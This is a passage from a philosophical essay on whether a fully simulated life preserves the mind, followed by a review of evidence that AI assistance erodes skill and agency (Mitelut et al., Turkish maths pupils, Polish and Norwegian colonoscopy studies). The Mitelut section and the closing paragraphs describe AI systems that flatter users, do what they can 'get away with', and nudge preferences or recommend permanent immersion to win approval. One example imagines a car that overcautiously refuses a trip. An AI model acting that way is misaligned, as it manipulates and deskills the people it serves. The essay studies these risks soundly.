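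## Whether experience could continue without thought about the world

Suppose premises 1 and 2 are true, and after some centuries in the house by the sea the woman has no mental content left. To conclude that she has no mind, we also need premise 3, that having a mind consists in having states with content. But a bare feeling of warmth may not be about anything, and she could still have feelings like that after her thoughts had ended.

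### Feelings that may be about nothing

Premise 3 goes back to Franz Brentano, who in 1874 sought a feature that separates mental phenomena from physical ones. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he revived an idea from Aristotle and Aquinas that every mental phenomenon has an object. Seeing is always seeing something, and hoping is always hoping for something, whereas a stone isn't about anything. Brentano later revised his account of these objects but kept the criterion. The essay also relies on this criterion, and its author grants that readers who believe in feelings without content will find the argument less persuasive.

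Beliefs fit Brentano's thesis easily, but pains, itches, orgasms and moods are harder to reconcile with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) quotes Georges Rey's remark that elation and depression seem to be overall states of oneself. Defenders of Brentano reply that a pain seems to be in some part of the body, as if that part were damaged. Horgan and Tienson (2002) mention people who feel pain in a limb they have lost, which makes sense if pain can misrepresent the body. Elation might similarly represent one's surroundings as beautiful and exciting.

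Ned Block finds such answers inadequate. *Global intentionalism and bodily sensations* (Speaks, 2009) quotes his challenge to say what an orgasm represents. "That there is an orgasm" isn't enough, because a reader can understand those words without feeling much. The philosopher Michael Tye suggested that it represents something very pleasing happening "down there", with the pleasingness rising and falling. Block answers that he can perceive this happening to his partner too, and it feels very different. Speaks sympathises but can't find a clear argument. Block may be assuming that a small difference in content can't produce a large difference in feeling, but it isn't obvious that the difference between oneself and someone else is small.

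In any case, Block is attacking a stronger claim than premise 3, namely that a feeling is nothing more than its content. Premise 3 could be true even if there is more to a feeling than its content, as long as every feeling needs some content. Similarly, a spoken joke needs words even though it is more than its words. The same point applies to vision. In *Attention and Mental Paint*, Block (2010) argues that what it is like to see a red, round object goes beyond the redness and roundness that one sees or represents, and he calls these extra qualities "mental paint". To help the woman, he would have to show that mental paint can remain when she no longer represents anything.

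Pain gives a better reason to think that some feelings have no content. As Speaks notes, a boat can exist unseen but a pain can't exist unfelt, so a pain doesn't seem to be something that a sensation detects. Defenders of Brentano can answer that the sensation detects bodily damage, which can exist unfelt. *Is Pain Representational?* objects that people label a tomato red when they look at it, but seem to have no concept that they use in the same way to label what a pain, itch or tickle detects. The paper concludes that these sensations don't represent any such property. Philosophers still disagree about this, so premise 3 is far from certain.

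### What would be left of pleasure

Even if some feelings need no content, many of the woman's pleasures do. She enjoys the view, is proud of her history of the bay, and is glad that her brother has come to stay. Without content, she might also lose the sight of the bay. Loar, in *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, reports that he can't conceive of visual experience apart from the objects and spaces it seems to show. If he is right, she would be left with feelings such as warmth, drowsiness, or a good mood about nothing in particular.

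Even these might not be pleasant. Patients on morphine can still feel a pain throb but no longer find it awful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this awfulness as including the desire that the pain stop. If pleasure similarly includes a desire for it to continue, a woman without desires might feel warm without enjoying it. However, the awfulness of pain may depend on what pain does in the brain, such as seizing attention, and not on what it represents. She could then still feel pleasure, since her brain works normally.

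Her body might also preserve some feelings, even if Brentano was right. If a pain represents the condition of a body part, her toothache is about a real tooth in the clinic, and her feeling of fullness after a meal is about her own stomach. Premise 2 would then be false for these sensations, because they connect her to something real and the demon's victim has no such connection. The superintelligence could remove this connection by replacing the signals from inside her body as well.

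### Content that comes from experience

Other philosophers accept that experience is always about something but deny that this requires contact with the world. They believe in phenomenal intentionality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) defines as aboutness that consists in what an experience is like for the person having it. Many of them think all other aboutness comes at least partly from this kind. If this kind depends only on the brain, premise 1 is false, and the woman could keep her thoughts as well as her feelings.

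Horgan and Tienson argue that someone who sees a red pen sees the red as belonging to an object in a certain place, and that this is part of what seeing it is like. They think conscious thoughts have a felt character too. For example, the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring" sounds the same whether people take it to be about guests or about going to see their family, but it strikes them differently.

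Horgan and Tienson then ask the reader to imagine a creature whose experiences have always been exactly like the reader's own, and to assume nothing else about it, so it might be a brain in a vat. When the reader seems to see a picture hanging crooked, so does the creature. Its experience is accurate only if there is a picture hanging crooked in front of it. The creature could even seem to check with a level. Horgan and Tienson conclude that the reader and the creature share a kind of content, even if the creature has never been near a picture.

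This doesn't yet show that the woman would go on having experiences, which the essay denies, because the story assumes that the creature has them. But Horgan and Tienson also argue that experience depends only on the brain. They point out that the world affects experience through the sense organs, and the sense organs affect it through nerve signals. The same brain activity would therefore produce the same experience, whatever caused the signals.

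But this argument is about how the world *causes* experience, and contact with the world could still be part of what experience is. Similarly, ink reaches a cheque only through a pen, but a forger's mark would not be the account holder's signature even if the ink were exactly the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that experience could be the source of content and still consist in keeping track of the environment. In that case, phenomenal intentionality wouldn't preserve the thoughts of a woman who had lost contact with the world.

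Loar concedes more to externalism. He agrees that what a thought refers to depends on causal and social relations outside the thinker, but says a thought can purport to refer without succeeding. A man who hallucinates a beast may think "that horrifying animal", and his thought seems to point at a particular thing although nothing is there. Externalists reply that he must at least be able to refer to animals in general. Loar denies this. He says he can apparently imagine being an isolated duplicate of his own brain, with thoughts directed at an outside world as well as "flutters and pains". He admits that this doesn't prove his view. Like readers who picture themselves at the woman's window, he may be imagining only his own thoughts.

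If Horgan and Tienson are right, even a girl born in the simulation has a full mental life, but many of her beliefs may be false. Her thought that there is a wooden boat in the bay is true only if there really is one. But Chalmers would say that her thought is about a virtual boat and is therefore true.

### Two women with identical brains

The essay's conclusion implies that two people with identical brains could differ in whether they have minds. Suppose another woman lives by a real bay and her brain happens to match the occupant's molecule for molecule. If the essay's argument is right, this woman thinks and the long-term occupant doesn't. The author accepts this and uses "zombies" to mean mindless beings that are physically just like us on the inside.

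Philosophers usually mean something stronger by "zombie". The zombies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* (2003) are exactly like conscious people in all physical respects but have no consciousness, and a whole zombie world would have the same seas and history as ours. Chalmers argues that such beings are conceivable and therefore possible, so the physical facts don't guarantee consciousness. The entry illustrates the dispute with an image from Saul Kripke. If God had created the entire physical universe, would God have to do anything more to make people conscious? Chalmers' argument implies yes, while physicalists, who think that everything is physical, say no.

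The essay's author can also answer no, which is why the essay describes its view as naturalistic. *Twilight of the Zombies* quotes Tye's statement that physicalists must believe that any world microphysically identical to ours would be like ours in every respect. McDowell and Brandom can accept this, because the two women live in physically different surroundings and have different histories. Similarly, we don't need anything non-physical to explain why a lump of rock orbiting a planet is a moon while an identical lump drifting through space is not.

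Still, being a moon makes no difference to what a rock is like in itself, whereas losing consciousness would seem to change everything for the woman. The essay's zombies are also a more practical worry than Chalmers'. Few people, if any, think Chalmers' zombies exist, and even someone who thinks they are possible can hold that the laws of nature rule them out in our world. But if the essay's argument is right, a superintelligence could produce mindless people with a clinic and a powerful enough computer.

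The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses how to interpret a zombie that smells roasting coffee and says it loves the smell. It is hard to call the zombie either mistaken or a liar. The occupant raises the same puzzle when she praises the sea air. According to the essay, she is neither mistaken nor lying, because her words no longer express a thought.

Some other philosophers think that people with identical brains could have different experiences. Fred Dretske and William Lycan hold that the redness in someone's experience of a tomato is just the redness that the experience represents. They also hold that what a brain state represents can depend on the person's surroundings, so they conclude that the colours people experience can too.

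Block objects with a story about Inverted Earth, a planet where all colours are reversed. Scientists drug a man, fit him with lenses that reverse colours, and take him there. The sky is yellow but looks blue to him through the lenses. Over the years, through slow switching, his word "blue" comes to mean yellow, as it does for the people there, and his thoughts change too. But it is hard to believe that the sky ever stops looking to him as it did at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the externalist reply that people don't notice changes in what their thoughts are about either, so the man's failure to notice any difference proves little. This is a fair reply about thoughts, but it is harder to accept that the blue of the woman's bay could disappear while her brain stayed exactly the same.

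### The functionalist reply

Many enthusiasts for simulated worlds would say that the woman's surroundings don't matter as long as her brain works as before. This is a natural conclusion for functionalists, who think that a mental state is defined by its causal relations to sensory inputs, other internal states and behaviour. To them, pain is roughly the state that injuries cause and that makes people wince and try to protect themselves. The woman's brain still takes in signals, compares them with memories and controls her movements, so a functionalist can say that she still thinks and feels. For the same reason, functionalists reject Chalmers' zombies as impossible.

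In a standard objection to functionalism, tiny people take over the work of someone's neurons and pass signals to one another by phone. The body behaves as before, but many people doubt that the system would be conscious. Some functionalists accept that it would be. Daniel Dennett adds that people who think they can imagine a zombie underestimate how much they have to imagine, because consciousness is a huge collection of abilities to handle information, not one separable thing.

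Functionalism answers the essay's argument only if the relevant causal relations begin and end inside the body. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some related theories explain content partly by relations to the external world. On such a theory, whether someone born in the simulation had beliefs about boats would depend on how the dispute over premise 2 is resolved.

### What different people would lose

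The table shows what a fully immersed occupant would eventually lose on each view, assuming the simulation doesn't give her the contact with a world that the first two views require.

| View | What she loses |
|---|---|
| Every mental state is about something, and this requires contact with a world | All mind |
| Thought requires contact with a world, but some feelings are about nothing | Thought but not feeling |
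| Experience supplies its own content and depends only on the brain | Nothing |
| The right processing inside the brain is enough for a mind | Nothing |

All hedonists would object to her losing her whole mind, but they would disagree about how bad it would be to lose only thought. A hedonist who cares only about how pleasant life feels might be content with centuries of elation about nothing. One who thinks pleasure means being pleased about something would say that she had no pleasure left. John Stuart Mill, who ranked the pleasures of the intellect above those of the body, would say that she had lost the best pleasures.

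People who value knowledge and achievement would find her loss of thought almost as bad as the loss of her whole mind. They could also object if she kept both, because she might, like the people in Nozick's machine, only believe she had written a history of a real harbour.

A planner who had to choose an arrangement for her wouldn't know which view was right. Suppose, for illustration, that the planner sees a 10 per cent chance that she would lose her whole mind, a 20 per cent chance that she would lose only thought, and a 70 per cent chance that she would lose nothing. Let full immersion be worth 100 if she keeps her whole mind and 0 if she loses all of it. A hedonist who values feeling without thought at 50 would give full immersion an expected value of 80. Someone who cares more about knowledge, and values feeling without thought at 5, would give it 71.

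If partial immersion is worth 90 and carries no such risk, both should choose it, even though both think she would most likely be better off in full immersion. If the only alternative were a life outside worth 60, both should choose full immersion. So even a substantial risk of losing one's mind doesn't by itself rule out full immersion, because the decision also depends on how good the alternatives are.

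The risk is also different for a whole population. If a drug has an independent one-in-ten chance of killing each patient, it would kill about 100,000 out of a million. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that full immersion destroys minds, and a million people with similar histories enter it, either all of them will eventually lose their minds or none will. The expected loss is the same, but only full immersion carries a serious risk of losing everyone. A planner who especially wanted to avoid this could keep some people in partial immersion, even if each of them would accept the gamble.

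The same uncertainty matters for people already inside the simulation. A planner worried about wasting resources might want to switch off a long-term occupant's life support because she may no longer have a mind. On the figures above, doing so would carry a 90 per cent chance of killing someone who could still feel. Bringing her out would be safer, because if she had stopped thinking for lack of contact with the world, living by a real harbour might in time allow her to think again.

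## The weaker claim: comfort that gradually reduces skill and agency

A man who lets an AI plan his meals, answer his letters and choose his holidays may get worse at planning, writing and choosing through lack of practice. This is the causal claim. It requires neither full immersion in a simulation nor any theory of mental content, and researchers can test it on people alive today. The man is in no danger of cognitive euthanasia, because he lives outside any simulation. He sees real things and argues with real people, so McDowell and Brandom would both agree that he can think.

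The loss could affect his skill, meaning what he can do without help. It could also affect his agency, which is harder to define.

### The options a person really has

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) define agency as the future availability of options and freedoms that lead to well-being, preferably many of them. Drawing on the philosopher Philip Pettit, they require that a person have several worthwhile goals to choose from and be able to achieve the one she chooses. A daughter whose family permits only one career doesn't meet the first requirement, and a keen sailor who can't get a boat doesn't meet the second, at least for sailing.

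Having agency in this sense is different from feeling in control. According to a theory that Mitelut and colleagues describe, the brain predicts what an action will bring about and compares the prediction with what the senses report. When the two match, the person feels that she caused the result. The comparison usually takes about a second, and it helps her tell whether she or somebody else moved her arm, but not whether somebody else gave her the idea to move it. She could therefore lose most of her influence over her life and still feel in charge of it. In the house by the sea, the woman's predictions would nearly always match, so she might feel more in control than any real sailor.

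The paper also gives a formula. It adds up the value of every goal open to a person:

F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₖ)

Here f(g) is what the goal g is worth to her long-term well-being, given her ability to achieve it. Suppose sailing, gardening and writing are each worth 10 to her, so F is 30. An AI then makes her a superb sailor, which raises sailing to 35, but she loses the other two goals. F is now 35, so by this measure her agency has grown, even though she has one goal instead of three.

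Mitelut and colleagues try to solve this problem with a penalty. Whenever a goal loses value, they multiply what remains by a number, which they don't specify. This doesn't work for a goal that has lost all its value, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Gardening and writing therefore still contribute nothing, and the total is still 35. A better formula would subtract something for each loss. If it subtracted twice the value lost, the sailor's score would be 35 minus 40, or minus 5, which fits the paper's aim of protecting people from such bargains.

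### Why a helpful machine might narrow what people want

Mitelut and colleagues argue that an AI system could reduce people's agency even if it did what they intended, understood them perfectly, never lied and had no hidden aims. Many researchers count a system as safe if it meets the first of these conditions.

In their account, the system chooses whichever action it predicts the user will rate most highly, given the user's goal. People can't judge proposals far more complicated than anything they have met before, so the system may settle for what it can "get away with". For example, it may flatter the user if praise earns a better rating than accurate criticism. The system can also raise its ratings by changing the user, because someone who wants a few predictable things is easier to please than someone with varied and changeable ambitions. Unless its objective counts against narrowing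 what people want, the system may do so simply because this makes its task easier.

The paper illustrates the danger with simulations of a person who repeatedly chooses among four actions. In the first, one action always gives a reward of 1, another gives 4 a quarter of the time, a third gives 10 a tenth of the time, and the last gives 100 once in a hundred tries. Each is worth 1 on average, so the person has no reason to prefer any of them and chooses at random. An AI watches 10,000 choices, and after each one it moves its estimate of that action's value a tenth of the way towards the latest reward. On average over ten runs, the AI ranked the four actions best 23, 28, 31 and 18 per cent of the time, respectively. It had formed preferences that the person didn't share, only because its estimates of risky actions fluctuated more.

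In the next simulation, the value the person places on each of the four actions drifts at random, to represent the influence of the wider world. The person still chooses all four about equally often. Mitelut and colleagues then add an AI that recommends the action it estimates the person values most and slightly raises that action's value. This increase is only one two-hundredth the size of the random influence, yet by the end of 10,000 steps the person chooses one action almost every time.

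Such a small nudge can matter because random pushes mostly cancel out. If each push is 1 up or 1 down with equal chance, 10,000 of them will typically leave a value about 100 from where it started. A nudge of 0.005 that always goes the same way adds 50 over the same 10,000 steps. In the paper's model, the nudge also favours an action already ahead, so it widens a lead that arose by chance.

This shows that weak but persistent influence can outweigh strong influence with no direction, but not that AI systems influence people this way, because Mitelut and colleagues built the nudge into their model. Their simulated person also never gets bored and has no friend who suggests trying something else. When they limited how far the AI could alter any value, all four actions stayed in use, a result they call trivial.

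The simulation also doesn't fully match the definition of agency. At the end, the person could still choose any of the four actions but no longer wants to. A man who falls in love with sailing and neglects his garden hasn't lost the option of gardening, and most people would say he has found what he likes. His agency falls only if he becomes unable to garden, or if the machine has made him unable to want to. Neglect might eventually make him unable to garden, since after twenty years without growing anything he may no longer know how. So part of the paper's argument depends on whether people lose skills they stop using.

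Mitelut and colleagues propose that AI systems predict how each action will affect people's future options, and give this separate weight alongside what users ask for. They admit that no machine could do this fully for everyone, so they suggest starting by checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This might stop a machine from imprisoning someone, but it would hardly prevent the gradual loss of skill that could come from having a machine do all of one's cooking.

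### Decisions given up for convenience

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) describes how people could lose control without being manipulated. He imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and makes better decisions than people do. People hand decisions over to it for that reason, or because they are tired or overwhelmed. Eventually they must either follow its decisions or accept worse results from their own. He adds that institutions would also come to prefer the AI's faster, more efficient decisions, which would make it harder for anyone to refuse.

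He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court puts a guardian in charge of someone it considers unable to manage their own affairs. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021. Her father controlled her money and daily schedule, although she was still performing complicated shows on world tours. Krook uses her case to show how it feels to have someone else make all your decisions, even supposedly for your own good.

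The comparison fits some parts of his story better than others. A court imposed a guardian on Spears, and she told a judge that she wanted her life back, whereas someone who asks an AI what to have for dinner can ignore the answer. The comparison is closer if he later finds that he can't manage without the AI, or that his bank will deal only with it.

Krook considers the objection that handing over decisions is often good for people. He cites a study of insurance claims in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage than human drivers, and 92 per cent fewer for injuries. He then imagines a car so cautious that it refuses to take its owner to a friend's birthday party on a rainy night. The refusal would restrict her freedom, but it is separate from the self-driving, because a passenger who gives up steering can still decide where to go if the car follows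 her instructions.

This matters for Krook's strongest assumption, that no reward can compensate for a loss of autonomy. He supports it by pointing to American slave owners, who falsely claimed that enslaved people were happy. Slavery was wrong even where its victims seemed content, but they had not chosen it and could not leave. Krook follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in connecting autonomy with second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. By that standard, a woman exercises autonomy when she thinks about how she wants to spend her time and decides to leave her tax return to a machine. She would lose that autonomy if she could no longer reconsider.

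Krook predicts that she would, because he thinks skills, like muscles, weaken when people stop using them. But some of his evidence is about effort rather than skill. In a survey of 319 office and professional workers by researchers at Microsoft, those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. They also spent less of their effort producing material and more of it checking and combining what the AI had produced. Krook concludes that the earlier skills waste away. However, people may put less effort into a task that they could still do unaided, so researchers have to test them without the tool to find out whether their skills have declined.

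### School mathematics

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, did this with nearly a thousand pupils. According to Dolan's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (2026), the experiment took place in autumn 2023 at a large secondary school in Turkey, in about fifty classes across three year groups. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher explained a topic, and the pupils practised on set problems, then sat an exam on similar problems without books, notes or computers. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their marks.

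The researchers randomly assigned pupils to three groups for practice. One group had only their textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and the third had GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers. Teachers helped write GPT Tutor's instructions, which also contained the correct solutions.

During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than those with textbooks, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the textbook group.

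The conversations show that this happened because most pupils with GPT Base asked for the answer and copied it. The model was right only about half the time, so some pupils copied mistakes. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but that might not help, since copying a correct answer may teach a pupil as little as copying a wrong one.

The pupils didn't notice the harm. Those with GPT Base thought they had learnt as much as the others, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. Knowledge at Wharton, published by the university where several of the researchers work, reports that even high-achieving pupils were too optimistic.

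This is strong evidence that the way pupils use a chatbot affects what they learn, because random assignment makes other explanations for the gap unlikely. But the experiment covered one subject at one school, and the exams came straight after practice. The pupils were also meeting the material for the first time, so the experiment measured a failure to learn rather than the loss of an ability. Those who did badly might have caught up after an evening of studying the textbook.

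Other studies found benefits. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, researchers gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors or no hints. People given ChatGPT's hints improved by 17 per cent, and those given none by less than 2 per cent. The ChatGPT group also improved more than people given the tutors' hints, though that difference could have been due to chance.

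*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes a mentoring scheme for disadvantaged students in which the AI could discuss strategy but not supply answers, and reports that AI used this way can help students manage their own learning. *From tool to scaffold* reports similarly encouraging results from Saudi students of English, who logged how they used AI for academic writing and checked what it told them. All of these schemes left some of the work to the learner, which fits the Turkish results, where pupils had trouble when the chatbot did the work for them.

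*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference according to how long students used the tools or which version of ChatGPT they had. This is mildly reassuring, because if dependence builds up, students who use AI for longer might be expected to do worse. But even a long course is much shorter than a working life, so the finding may not hold over decades of use.

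### Doctors after years of practice

Researchers need to study experts to find out whether people lose a skill they already have. Doctors who perform colonoscopies use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

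*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years in practice. The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

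A loss of 6 points would mean that, in six of every hundred patients, doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less motivated and attentive without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less when AI helped them look for polyps, a class of growths that includes adenomas.

But several other things changed over the same months. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of relevant examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and the extra work may have made the doctors hurry. The patients also differed, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The centres that had started with the highest rates fell furthest,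 which often happens after an unusually good spell. And the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

Dependence on the tool may not fully explain the decline in the doctors' results. On days when the AI was on, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, still below the old rate of 28.4 per cent, though this difference could be chance. If they had only come to depend on the AI, their results should have recovered when they had it. Perhaps they had become less careful on all days, or perhaps busier clinics and different patients lowered the rate whether or not the AI was on.

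Pedersen, Mori and colleagues looked for a lasting effect in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). They followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

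| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the doctors stopped using it, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. Six of the 13 doctors ended with lower rates than they began with, five with higher rates and two with about the same.

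These results don't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the final rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 31 per cent, and the bottom of that range would be a fall nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, one only 14. The less experienced doctors had also gained well over a year of practice by then, which could have hidden any harm from the AI.

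Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies addressed different questions. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Deskilling might therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. This is plausible, but the Norwegian study didn't test unaided work while AI was in regular use, so it can't show that performance dipped and then recovered.

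Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection rates held steady after their hospital introduced AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas even improved faster. A commentary on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a "reassuring signal", although three years of ordinary practice might explain the improvement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

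### Poor performance and lost ability

Someone who does badly without a tool may never have learnt the skill, as with the Turkish pupils. She may still have the skill but not be trying, because she is used to the machine catching what she misses. Or she may have lost it. All three produce the same low score, but they need different remedies. The pupil needs teaching, and the inattentive doctor perhaps needs a warning or a week without the machine. Someone who has lost the skill would have to relearn it, though she might do so much faster than a beginner.

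To tell these apart, researchers would have to test people without the tool before they start using it, at intervals while they use it, and again some time after they stop. They would also need a similar group who never used it, to allow for practice and ageing. Neither colonoscopy study did all of this. The evidence so far shows that a chatbot can stop beginners from learning, and suggests that experts who use AI may do worse when they work without it. It doesn't yet show that AI has made anyone permanently less able.

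The causal claim could still be true over longer periods. These studies took a single tool away from people who still worked most things out for themselves. The man who leaves his meals, letters and holidays to an AI gives up much more, perhaps for decades. No experiment has lasted that long, so estimates of the effect on him depend on how far one trusts the comparison with muscles.

### Delegation as an extension of the mind

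Many people would reply that tests without the tool measure the wrong thing. Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the best-known case for this in "The Extended Mind" (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. He looks up a museum's address there, while Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. On this view, taking away the notebook to test Otto's memory would be like testing Inga's after damaging her brain.

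Clark has since applied the same thinking to generative AI. If people have always thought with the help of writing, maps and instruments, it may be right to assess a doctor and her AI together. By that measure, AI often helps. In *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, which covers more than 17,000 colonoscopies, doctors using AI found adenomas in 29.5 per cent of patients, compared with 27.3 per cent without it. However, the additional growths were mostly very small, and AI made no significant difference to the detection of advanced ones.

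Whether this trade-off is worth it depends on how often the tool is available. Suppose that, compared with before she had the AI, a doctor finds adenomas in two more patients per hundred when it is on and in six fewer when it is off. She finds adenomas in more patients overall only if it is on for more than three-quarters of her examinations. If it were always on, her unaided skill would matter only in an emergency, just as few people now need to multiply long numbers in their heads.

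Clark and Chalmers don't count everything a person consults as part of her mind. Otto's notebook counts because he always has it with him, can use it easily, and trusts its contents, which he accepted when he wrote them down. A pupil who copies an answer from GPT Base has never accepted the reasoning behind it, and often couldn't explain that reasoning. The chatbot is more like a classmate who does his homework. A chatbot that recorded conclusions the pupil had worked out himself would be closer to Otto's notebook.

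The company that controls an AI system can alter it remotely or start charging people to use it, which nobody can do with Otto's notebook. People who depend on such a system therefore have less agency in Mitelut and colleagues' sense, even if the system makes them more capable while it works.

Delegation also frees time and effort. A historian who no longer has to copy out documents by hand can read more of them, and may become a better historian. The benefit depends on how people use that time and effort. When an AI takes over one task, they can move on to a harder one, but if the AI is better at that too, they face the problem of redundancy that Bostrom describes and may have little reason to keep up any skill.

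In full immersion, the woman in the clinic doesn't know that the superintelligence exists and never consults it, so it fails the extended mind conditions that Otto's notebook meets. If it were part of her mind, its dealings with the outside world might count as hers, which might protect her from cognitive euthanasia.

### What the experiments leave open

None of this evidence supports the constitutive claim that thought needs contact with the world. A pupil who gets a problem wrong has a false belief about the problem, and a doctor who overlooks an adenoma believes that the bowel is clear. These errors have mental content just as correct answers do. Even if their skills declined until they could do nothing useful, they could still think about mathematics and bowels, though badly. So this decline would not end in cognitive euthanasia, however long it continued.

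The reassuring results don't count against the constitutive claim either. That claim is that isolation would end thought, and the Norwegian doctors who kept their skill were among real patients and colleagues throughout the study.

The two claims could still be connected in practice, because gradual dependence might make people more willing to enter full immersion. The man who leaves his simulation for four hours a week to protect his mind loses about 2.4 per cent of the value of his life if the outings are otherwise worthless to him. Suppose he then forgets how to cook, find his way about or put up with people who disagree with him, and the hours outside become as unpleasant as his simulated hours are pleasant. He now loses about 4.8 per cent, so he has twice as much reason to stop going out, although the risk to his mind is the same as before.

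He may also be a poor judge of how dependent he has become. The Turkish pupils were wrong about what they had learnt that same morning, and the feeling of control that Mitelut and colleagues describe can outlast real control. If he already leaves most of his decisions to an AI, he will probably ask it whether he should move in for good. An AI that aims for his approval might recommend the move, since in a personal simulated world it would control nearly everything that could displease him. Mitelut and colleagues briefly imagine a similar future, in which AI systems gradually reduce human relationships to some "minimum acceptable" level and, in the extreme case, people live only in virtual reality.

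Losing the ability to manage outside the simulation affects the value of any consent a person gives beforehand. Someone who prefers the simulation is choosing between two lives only if he could manage outside, and his agreement means much less if he can't.

Such dependence isn't inevitable. GPT Tutor gave pupils a lot of help without lowering their exam results, because it left some of the work to them. An AI that ran a man's household could likewise have him plan a week's meals now and then, or find his own way across town. He might well find this irritating and switch it off, and an AI optimized only for his approval would let him.
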